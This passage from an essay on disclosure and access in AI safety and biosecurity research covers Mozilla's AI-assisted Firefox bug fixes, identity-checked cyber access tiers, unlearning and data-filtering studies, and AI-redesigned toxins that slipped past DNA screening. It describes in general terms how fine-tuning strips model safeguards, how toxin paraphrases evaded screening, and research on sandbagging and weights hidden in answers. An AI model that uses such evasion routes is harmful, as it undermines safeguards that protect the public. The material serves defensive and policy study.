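6. The finder publishes the technical details, so that other programmers can learn from the mistake.

If the 90 days pass without a patch, the finder normally publishes despite the risk, because users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature and maintainers who expect publication have a reason to hurry. The wait after a patch is necessary because attackers can study what the patch changed and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

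Anthropic now publishes a hash of each finding it is holding back. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that a secure enclave uses to identify its software. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays on the list. Readers cannot tell from a hash whether an unpublished finding is real, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

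### The Firefox bugs

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the best account of what a defender can do with the model. Mozilla had tried earlier language models, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. In February 2026 Anthropic sent it a first set of flaws. Mozilla then built its own system around Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. The system runs many copies of the model and tells each to look for a flaw in one file. Each copy must write a test that triggers the flaw, which gets rid of most of the guesses. Mozilla's engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is, and write and review the fix.

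When Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, it put the new model into the same system. Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April altogether, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the remaining 152, and Mozilla had found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were found with Claude Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models, and a third with older methods such as feeding the browser random input until it crashes.

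These repairs are well documented, but Mozilla has not shown that each of the 180 bugs would let an attacker take over someone's computer. It rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that a determined attacker could use it, without building an attack to check. A real attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla also saw in its logs that the model repeatedly tried a line of attack that an earlier design change had blocked.

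Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times more bugs for Firefox 150 than it had for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that gain must come from Mozilla's own methods, which Mozilla says it greatly improved over the same months.

Mozilla could also repair what it found. More than 100 people contributed code, and because the company was searching its own program, it did not have to find a maintainer, persuade them that the flaw was real and wait for a fix. It normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published a sample of twelve early so that other projects would start looking for flaws.

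### More flaws than anyone can fix

Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the 90-day periods had barely begun.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what has happened since, covering flaws of every severity that its Claude models found in open-source software.

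| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and they confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

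Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 14% in May, when the count covered only serious flaws. The number of patches had grown, but the number of reports had grown at least as fast. The actual number of patches is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic can miss a patch that nobody announces.

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw stops making sense when a small project receives many reports at once. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If a project's only maintainer received reports of 20 such flaws on the same day and fixed them one at a time, six would be fixed after 90 days. The finder would then publish the other 14 while users were still exposed. The maintainer would need 40 weeks to fix all 20.

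To avoid overloading maintainers, Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. But while Anthropic delays a report, the maintainer doesn't know about the security hole, and someone else with a similar model could find it.

At the same time, Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports from 1 January 2027 onwards get 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. In the example above, a 30-day limit would give the maintainer time for two repairs. The shorter limits presumably reflect the real danger that attackers will soon find flaws just as quickly. But deadlines mostly work on people who could go faster if they tried, and an unpaid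 maintainer such as Lasse Collin of XZ Utils often can't. Overloaded maintainers are also more likely to welcome help from a stranger, which is how Jia Tan gained access to XZ Utils.

Anthropic has also struggled to keep to deadlines. In June the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit and were still unpublished, with 168 more due within a month. Since then Anthropic has published details of many findings on its dashboard. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits pay for more use of the model, but the shortage is of people to check its findings and fix the flaws. Some of the grants are also meant to automate repairs, which would help more.

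### Identity checks instead of an office

OpenAI took a different view of who should get such tools. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that a code owner and an attacker could use exactly the same words to ask for help finding vulnerabilities. A filter based only on the words would have to block both requests or neither, so OpenAI decided to relax its filters for people whose identity it had checked.

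A week after Anthropic announced its chosen partners, OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective criteria such as proof of identity. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

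By October, Anthropic had moved much closer to the same approach. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that security professionals can apply for. The original partners move into the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must prove | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: their identity, an age of at least 18, and a physical security key. Organisations: their security work and plans | Fewer refusals on some general models, though not the strongest, for defensive work |
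| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | More than for Blue, with tighter access controls | Models trained for security work, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their work. Organisations: their registration and basic security controls | Fewer blocks on Claude models, including Mythos, for defensive work |
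| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | A record of professional testing, and background checks on staff | Help with authorised attacks on systems |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that the tier below does not meet | Help with testing systems such as power grids |

An individual can apply to OpenAI entirely from home. She needs a paid account and a physical key that plugs into or touches her device, and must then prove her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this includes a government ID check. She may use the relaxed model only on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test.

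About six months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to some 50 organisations, a bug hunter working alone can apply to use newer Mythos models with fewer blocks. Anthropic aims to answer individual applications within two days, whereas METR reviewed the company's reports for a year before its staff got desks there. Anthropic can answer quickly because applicants receive much less than METR did. They can ask the model more questions but see nothing of its internals or how Anthropic trained it.

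The identity check ties an account to a real person, and the key makes a stolen password useless. Neither would stop someone like KnowBe4's impostor, with a good forgery and a real record of skill, so the companies keep monitoring people after approving them. Anthropic records nearly all members' use to look for misuse and can withdraw access at its own discretion.

### Who is left out

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and applicants must be at least 18 and have a suitable key. OpenAI says its support staff can neither overturn nor explain a failed identity check. The programme may offer another attempt, but an honest applicant could still be shut out if the system wrongly rejects their documents.

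Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, regardless of skill. At Anthropic, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements exclude new front companies, but also skilled testers who have just started a legitimate business.

No tier is designed for alignment research. A volunteer who wants to study whether a less guarded model deceives its users is not defending a computer system, and Anthropic's programme changes only the safeguards that concern hacking. She would still have to negotiate access with the company, as METR and Apollo Research do.

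### Flaws in the AI models themselves

Some AI companies invite outsiders to report flaws in the companies' own products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers ordinary technical vulnerabilities in its websites and applications. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report. The programme's terms require participants to confirm each flaw and supply a working demonstration. Participants also give Anthropic full rights to use their reports, including the right to share them with others who need to fix the problem.

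A way around a model's safeguards is harder to handle than a bug in a website. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, so the company has to train the model further or add a filter, and it may not know whether the fix is complete. The same trick may also work on a rival's model. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed, but publishing reveals the trick to everyone at once. If the researcher accepts a bounty with an NDA, she needs the company's permission to warn the others or let independent researchers check the fix.

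Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation may have their accounts suspended or be threatened with a lawsuit, because testing whether a model will give harmful answers can look just like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies voluntarily commit to a *legal safe harbour*, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a *technical safe harbour*, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

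Companies already accepted applications from outsiders to test models before release, and gave some of these testers free computing credits. Longpre and colleagues call these useful first steps but want protection that the company controls less. A company that picks its own testers can leave out its critics. One objection is that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher. A company's promise to protect only good-faith work would not shield that person from a lawsuit, but the company would have to investigate before closing the account, and by then the person may have the harmful answer.

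There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the proposal. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many firms, records whether each programme offers the standard legal protection for security research and whether it offers a separate one for AI research. For a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed, the standard protection is marked as true and the field for AI research is blank. A blank field on a closed programme is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the bounty that replaced the programme offers the AI protection.

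The identity-checked programmes are the closest thing companies have built since 2024. They solve part of the problem, because a verified member has less reason to fear that a filter will mistake her work for an attack. But she is supposed to test software that she owns or has permission to test, and the AI company decides whether its own model counts. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher who wanted to show that Claude's safeguards fail would therefore depend on Anthropic's goodwill, even though her findings could embarrass the company.

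## Biology: results that could help make a weapon

Mozilla could safely publish details of some Firefox bugs once it had fixed them. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon usually have no fix to wait for, so they have to decide what to publish without knowing when, if ever, the information they withhold will become harmless.

### Reporting a danger without adding to it

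Suppose testers find that a chatbot can spot the mistake that usually ruins a difficult laboratory step. If they publish the question and the correct answer, readers get that help without the chatbot. Readers also learn from the report which step most people get wrong and which model to ask about the next one.

Testers can avoid most of this risk by publishing only a total score. They might report that a model answered 60% of their laboratory questions correctly and that specialists averaged 40%. Readers would learn that the model is worrying, but nothing they could use in a laboratory. However, they couldn't check whether the questions were hard or the marking was fair. A review such as SecureBio's for Anthropic partly makes up for this, because an outside specialist reads evidence that the public can't see.

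Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private tests were holding back research because outsiders could not measure whether their methods made a model safer. They built a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which cost more than $200,000 to make and in one version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. For instance, questions on expert-level virology stand in for questions on how to build a weapon.

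At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether the question gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, but kept them as a private test. The two models it tried scored about the same on the private and public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones. This evidence is modest because 122 questions are too few to show small differences. A model that guessed every answer, with four choices per question, would usually score between 17% and 33%.

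A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts it knows into a plan.

Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test *unlearning*, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer answer certain kinds of question. Their method cut the biology score of the model Yi-34B from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 73% to 69%, but the method also removed a lot of harmless introductory virology. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could give the altered model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists.

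### Deep Ignorance

Unlearning suits a model that stays on a company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier research had shown that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, would undo safeguards added after the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing hazardous text from the data before training. The team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which had started as a chat server for volunteers.

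They designed a filter with two stages. The first searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from the scientific papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Documents with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier checked whether the text really dealt with a sensitive subject. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

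The team preferred to risk removing too much. They filtered the main body of training text with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final phase, where it kept some harmless science that the word list would have removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, and the team trained another on unfiltered text for comparison.

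WMDP has a weakness as a test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and wrote a harder version in which a model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the team found no loss on general tests.

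They then attacked their own models by training them on 24,453 biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much tampering as earlier safeguards. The main alternative was *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. It stopped working even after extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

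The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power, and cite the cost of making WMDP. They admit that nobody knows how much effort it would take to assemble a collection of truly hazardous text, or how well training on it would work.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using a passage that somebody shows it. When the team supplied a paper's abstract with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model received both extra training and a relevant passage. This weakness matters less because a person who has already found the right passage can read it without a model.

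The team was able to release its models and code because it was trying to remove a dangerous ability. Success would give the public a less dangerous model, and failure would only add another small model weaker than those already available. The team used only existing proxy material and introduced no new kind of attack. It withheld the text that the filter had removed, which would have made it easier to put the knowledge back.

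As a tradeoff, the study tests only safer material, and it does not show whether filtering would keep a much larger model from working out hazardous methods from the ordinary biology that remains. Someone with real hazardous material would have to test that, and probably couldn't publish the details. But people who can run such a test privately can now start from a public method.

### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

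Tests with substitutes can't show whether a defence stops the real threat. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and careful companies screen each order for sequences that resemble known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to rewrite a well-known toxin thousands of times, changing its sequence while trying to preserve its shape. The screening software at two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, let the rewritten versions through.

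The pair came to call the work *The Paraphrase Project*, and Horvitz's page on it dates their first report to 27 October 2023. More people then learned of the gap in stages, according to Horvitz and his partners on a Microsoft Research podcast and Horvitz's essay for Microsoft, *When AI Meets Biology*.

| When | Who knew |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Microsoft, the two companies, a small group at the workshop, and a few trusted contacts, including White House biosecurity staff |
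| The next ten months or so | A working team from DNA companies, screening-software developers, a university and non-profits, with advice from government agencies |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members |
| December 2024 | Anyone who read a cautious first version of the paper |
| 2 October 2025 | Anyone who read *Science*, with the most sensitive material available only on application |

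The public therefore learned of the problem after more than 13 months and got the full paper after just over 23 months. An official who had read the first report at the workshop warned Horvitz early on that he would probably not want to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

The team borrowed its approach from coordinated disclosure in software security. One member, Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided they could tell anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is sensible, because telling such a person adds little danger and may gain the team a helper.

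The consortium heard about the gap only when it could also get the repair, which kept the risk of a leak down while the secret was most useful to an attacker. If each of the paper's twelve authors had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. Adding one person from each of 40 companies would raise it to 41%.

Wittmann recalls that the first patches took a week or two. The team then repeated the exercise with 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins to test whether the patches worked beyond a single toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

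Press accounts give different figures for the improvement. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that each patched program missed only a few percent of cases. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average detection rate of 72%, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught. The most likely explanation is that the 72% figure includes many designs that would probably not work. The team judged this from predicted shapes, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would be toxic because they were never made.

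The patches did not end the need for secrecy. eWeek notes that some DNA sellers do not screen orders at all, so someone could still buy from them a sequence that a patched program would catch. The AI tools also keep improving. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium, wants the study repeated every six months, since its tools were already two years old when the paper came out.

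### Managed access through IBBIS

According to Wittmann, the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that other people could reproduce the work and build defences, while others feared it would guide an attacker. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, and that reviewers asked for details the team had held back.

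The team found a way out through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now looks after the sensitive material. This is *managed access*, in which a custodian releases data or methods only to applicants it has checked. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the paper's authors, says the team asked of each item whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier than it already was with free tools. Items that made no difference went into the paper. The team sorted the rest into three tiers:

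1. The rewritten protein sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of generating them.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged, which would help quite a bit more.
3. The complete software for producing and testing them.

Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. Alexanian wants most serious applicants to succeed. Those without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one, and rejected applicants get a list of reasons, which they can dispute. By comparison, OpenAI's support staff cannot tell applicants why they failed the identity check for its cybersecurity programme.

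Horvitz's team also let IBBIS release material once the danger has passed, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the service indefinitely, following the model of a long-running Stanford study of AI. Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

An independent researcher can in principle apply from home, which makes this the most open way of sharing restricted material in any of the cases so far. But IBBIS, like Meta with LLaMA, cannot recall what it has sent out, so much depends on the committee's judgement of people it may know only through their documents, which can be plausible even for an impostor, as they were at KnowBe4. Requiring third-tier applicants to work on a custodian's computers would reduce that risk but would make the software harder to build on.

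Other people want to apply managed access to biological AI more widely, because anyone who has the right data can train a model like Evo 2 on what its developers left out. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data, but when other researchers later trained it on some of them, it became better at predicting the rest.

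Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, therefore favours controlling access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce for future models, with protections matched to the risk. She says it is still an open question whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or more. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controls on the AI tools themselves, which vary with a tool's risk and the kind of access a user wants. The plan is also meant to keep access fair. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares it with a proposal for controlling data, published in *Science*, and finds that both would leave most biological data and tools open to everyone. Restricting only a small part also makes it easier to check the people who want access.

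### The argument over secrecy in biosecurity

Horvitz knew whom to tell and could reach the heads of two DNA companies and the White House, and Microsoft could pay for an endowment. Someone new to biosecurity who noticed the same gap would probably have had no such contacts.

Some of the sharpest criticism of secrecy comes from biosecurity researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They argue that newcomers cannot learn what is safe to discuss, because senior people disagree about it and explaining why an idea is dangerous may spread it. Newcomers therefore defer to senior people without understanding their reasons. Many focus on a few approved projects, such as better protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, when other defences might be just as good. In AI alignment, by contrast, beginners can read long public arguments between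 experts and join in.

The critics also think secrecy leads to worse decisions about money and policy. One of their examples is a stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion. Since they last only about five years, maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, not counting storage. Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely a catastrophic pandemic is and whether respirators would stop it. Advocates who won't discuss either question are asking a government to take their word for it, and officials have good reason to be suspicious.

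Those who favour caution reply that sharing too much could do far more harm than sharing too little. Too much secrecy gives newcomers a worse education and wastes some money, but people can correct both later. A single published idea might contribute to a pandemic that kills millions, and nobody could withdraw it. Alexanian reports that some of the experts the team consulted would therefore never share such information, while others thought it impossible to build defences without sharing it.

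A milder reply is that dangerous information explains only part of the silence. Grant-makers also stay quiet because writing takes time and they worry about their reputations and about offending future donors. They could overcome these obstacles without any risk to the public. Many topics are also safe to discuss, such as how to strengthen the international norm against biological weapons. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help with the respirators, where the disputed facts are the sensitive ones.

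The screening study gives each side some support. Keeping the gap private until the patches were ready harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and Diggans says the consortium's members were grateful. But Alexanian found that the paper persuaded people because it contained data. Many earlier warnings about AI and biology gave few specifics, probably out of caution, and readers found them less convincing.

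The critics propose a manual on what counts as hazardous, a hotline for doubtful cases and a gated online forum. A manual would help with common questions, but a precise list of forbidden subjects would direct attackers to the most promising ones. The manual would therefore have to describe hazardous information in general terms, which would leave the difficult cases unsettled.

A newcomer could text the hotline to ask whether an idea was safe to discuss, and where. Only one more person would learn the idea, and the newcomer would get a second opinion before acting alone, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse. The adviser would need to be an expert, and experts are short of time. The adviser would also be tempted to say no too often, since nobody gets blamed for a harmless idea that stays private. A second expert could check for this by reviewing some of the answers,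 which would be kept in a private record.

The forum would allow real discussion, and moderators could teach members what was too dangerous to share. But, like porby's shared system for alignment research, it would become more likely to leak with each new member. Moderators could limit the forum to moderately sensitive subjects, or admit only people who could already work out the dangerous parts, as the screening team did. The second rule would exclude the newcomers whom the critics want to help. A beginner with one doubtful idea probably needs the hotline more than the forum, because she only wants an answer about her own idea.

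## How much alignment work has to be done on site

In the cases so far, secrecy seldom required anyone to be in a particular building.

| Case | What the holder restricted | How people got access | Did they have to be there? | What stayed remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and Conjecture | Ideas that might speed up AI | Personal acquaintance, plus written lists at Conjecture | At MIRI, for the main projects, until 2020 | Much of MIRI's secret work after its office closed |
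| SPAR | Almost nothing | Essays and interviews | No | Everything |
| XZ Utils and KnowBe4 | Control of the code, and a company's network | Two years of useful patches, or interviews and an identity card | No | Everything, including both deceptions |
| Tests before release | Unreleased models and company documents | The evaluator's reputation and an NDA | Only for classified tests | Nearly all the testing |
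| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, records and conversations | A year of earlier reviews | Anthropic provides desks, but how much work must happen there is unclear | METR's earlier reviews |
| OpenAI's assessors | Models in training, transcripts and safety documents | Screening by OpenAI | Yes, for the sensitive material | Work on released models and public documents |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A model that finds security holes | Important software to protect, later an identity check | No | Everything |
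| Redesigned toxins | Protein sequences and the software that made them | Review by a committee at IBBIS | No | Everything |

OpenAI is the only company in the table that clearly requires outsiders to be on site to protect its secrets. MIRI also wanted people in Berkeley, but it kept most of its research secret after the office closed.

### Why some secrets stay in the building

Anthropic let organisations across the world question Claude Mythos Preview from their own offices. OpenAI keeps its training transcripts in its building, although a thief could do much less with a transcript than with a model that finds security holes. The main difference is that someone who reads the training records may learn how to build a similar model, while someone who can only question a model gets just its answers. Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive material are computing and training information.

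Whether work has to be done on site also depends on the size of the secret. A daily limit on exports protects a model's weights because they are so large. But a page of text takes up only about three kilobytes, so the same limit would not stop someone from quickly exporting a written description of a training method, and a phone camera would bypass it completely. Software can therefore protect a very large secret remotely, but to protect a short one, a company has to watch the person reading it. This is probably the best justification for OpenAI's on-site rule, though an assessor can still memorise a page.

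A company can easily monitor people who use a model through its servers, as Anthropic does with its cybersecurity tools, but IBBIS cannot monitor people after sending them its files.

How long a secret stays sensitive seems to affect how carefully its holder chooses people more than where those people work. A toxin sequence could stay dangerous for decades, yet IBBIS sends its material to approved applicants' own computers. OpenAI keeps its training methods in the building, although they lose much of their value once competitors catch up. Where people work depends more on who would bear the loss from a leak. OpenAI would lose an advantage over its competitors, whereas IBBIS has no competitors and wants serious researchers to use its material.

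### What 208 research projects needed

These cases can't show how common restrictions are, because each was chosen for involving one. An estimate of how much alignment work must be done on site also has to separate work that rules require to be done there, work that people choose to do there for the pay, computing power or mentoring, and work that never happens outside the companies because outsiders cannot get the material.

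Published project lists give some evidence about all three. SPAR described 137 projects for spring 2026. MATS (2025) summarised the work of the 98 scholars in its summer 2025 cohort, which comes to 71 posters after removing repeats. The table below counts each project once, under the most restricted thing its description seems to require. Few descriptions say which models the team would use, so projects that read a network's internal activity or train it further count as needing an open-weight model, and projects that only query a model count as needing a public one.

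| What the project seems to need | SPAR, spring 2026 | MATS, summer 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No existing AI model (laws, surveys, chips, pure theory) | 47 | 14 | 61 (29%) |
| Public models, through an ordinary account | 27 | 19 | 46 (22%) |
| Open-weight models, or small ones the team trains itself | 55 | 35 | 90 (43%) |
| Unreleased models or a company's internal records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Material or findings that could be hazardous or help attackers | 8 | 3 | 11 (5%) |
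| Total | 137 | 71 | 208 |

Another person sorting the same descriptions would move some projects between the second and third rows. For example, a MATS project on detecting models that deliberately underperform is listed under public models, but the team may have altered open-weight models to create its test cases. The zeros are more reliable, because no description mentions an unreleased model or a company's private files.

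Selection explains at least part of those zeros. SPAR is remote, so its mentors propose projects that people can do remotely. MATS is a partial check on this, because most of its scholars work in person and could in principle have used restricted material. But MATS publishes its scholars' posters, and a company would be unlikely to let its secrets appear on one. Some MATS mentors worked at AI companies and could have tried an idea on an internal model without the summary mentioning it. Both programmes also last about three months, which is too short for lengthy negotiations over access.

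None of the 208 projects needed unreleased models, so the true share among the kind of project that such programmes advertise is probably below 1.5%. That figure can't be applied to all alignment research, because the projects are not a random sample of it. Newcomers still have plenty to work on without any company's permission.

The 11 possibly hazardous projects mostly start from public material. One SPAR project tests whether AI models trained on biological data can improve screening of DNA orders for AI-designed threats. Another examines how one country could sabotage another's AI development. At MATS, scholars trained language models to attack smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, and measured the results in dollars. Simon Lermen used language models to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News. Among 3,403 employees of AI companies, he found 71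 real accounts, which a spy could use to choose whom to approach.

In projects like these, the danger is in the results. The team never asks for restricted material, so checking people before they receive it would not help. The programme would have to review the findings before the team publishes them, and preferably the topic before the team starts.

### Studying a substitute

At least six of the 208 projects study something that happens inside an AI company by using a substitute for it. In one SPAR project, the team would investigate why reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out reasoning that people can barely read. They would build a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a trait researchers want to study, whereas OpenAI could look at o3's training records.

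Two more SPAR projects study inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is allowed, so that learning it does not lead the model to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic uses this method to train its commercial models. The mentors can test it on models they train themselves, but cannot see how it affected Claude.

The remaining three concern a company's defences. SPAR's FragGuard looks for people who split a harmful request across several conversations, a tactic a company could study in its real traffic. MATS scholars worked on spotting customers who train a model to misbehave and on detecting stolen model weights hidden in ordinary answers.

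Outside researchers can sometimes learn enough from a substitute for what they would study at a company. If a method fails on a small open-weight model, for example, its developers have reason to worry that it will fail on larger ones. But researchers cannot use a substitute to measure how often something happens at the company. None of the 208 projects examines whether a company's staff followed its safety rules, and an outsider could not build a substitute for that.

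### Which research areas reveal most

Governments that distrust each other face a harder version of the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of safety research by what a country might give away by working on them with a rival. The criteria are whether the work would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. The table starts with the area that exposes least.

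| Area | Risk of exposing sensitive information | Risk of helping the rival in particular | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as shared safety standards | Minimal | Minimal | Very little, because they write down what everyone already knows |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a country used | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Details of chips and of a data centre's security |
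| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Details of existing national systems |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and ways to get more out of a model |

Infrastructure and evaluations carry similar information risks, but infrastructure is riskier overall because a rival could use shared computers for other purposes or hide a backdoor in shared software. These rankings are informed judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues stress that they do not mean countries should avoid the riskier areas.

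The reasons for the ratings also apply to a company working with strangers. Telling a language model to "think step by step" gave much better results on many tasks. Evaluators use the instruction to measure how well a model can do, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Sharing a good test can therefore mean sharing a way to improve a model. Verification is safer because the two sides can agree in advance what an inspector will see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An evaluator's account on a company's servers can be limited in much the same way.

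If a government could safely share an area of research with a rival, a company could usually share it with volunteers. An area that is unsafe to share with a rival may still be safe to share with volunteers, because Bucknall and colleagues worry mainly about national security. They also leave out interpretability and alignment training, which account for a large share of the SPAR and MATS projects. The risk of sharing interpretability work depends much more on the model than on the topic, since a study of a network's internal activity reveals far more about a secret model than about one that anyone can download.

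The risk varies even within a single area such as model testing, where checking for biased answers requires nothing sensitive but checking whether a model can help make a weapon may require classified facts. Volunteers already work on lower-risk problems. At least eight of SPAR's 137 projects deal with verification, including ways to monitor chip production and to prove that a company is running the model it claims to run.

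### Where the researchers work

The most detailed head count comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). It found about 620 full-time jobs, or the equivalent in part-time ones, in technical safety research in September 2025. Another 500 or so were in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Adding up its technical entries by type of employer gives roughly this picture:

| Employer | Technical staff |
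|---|---|
| Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5) | 90 |
| University groups | 130 |
| Government, nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute | 50 |
| METR (31) and Apollo Research (19) | 50 |
| Other non-profits, companies and independent researchers | 300 |

These numbers are rough. The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website and listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then 40. A commenter objected that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and the author largely agreed.

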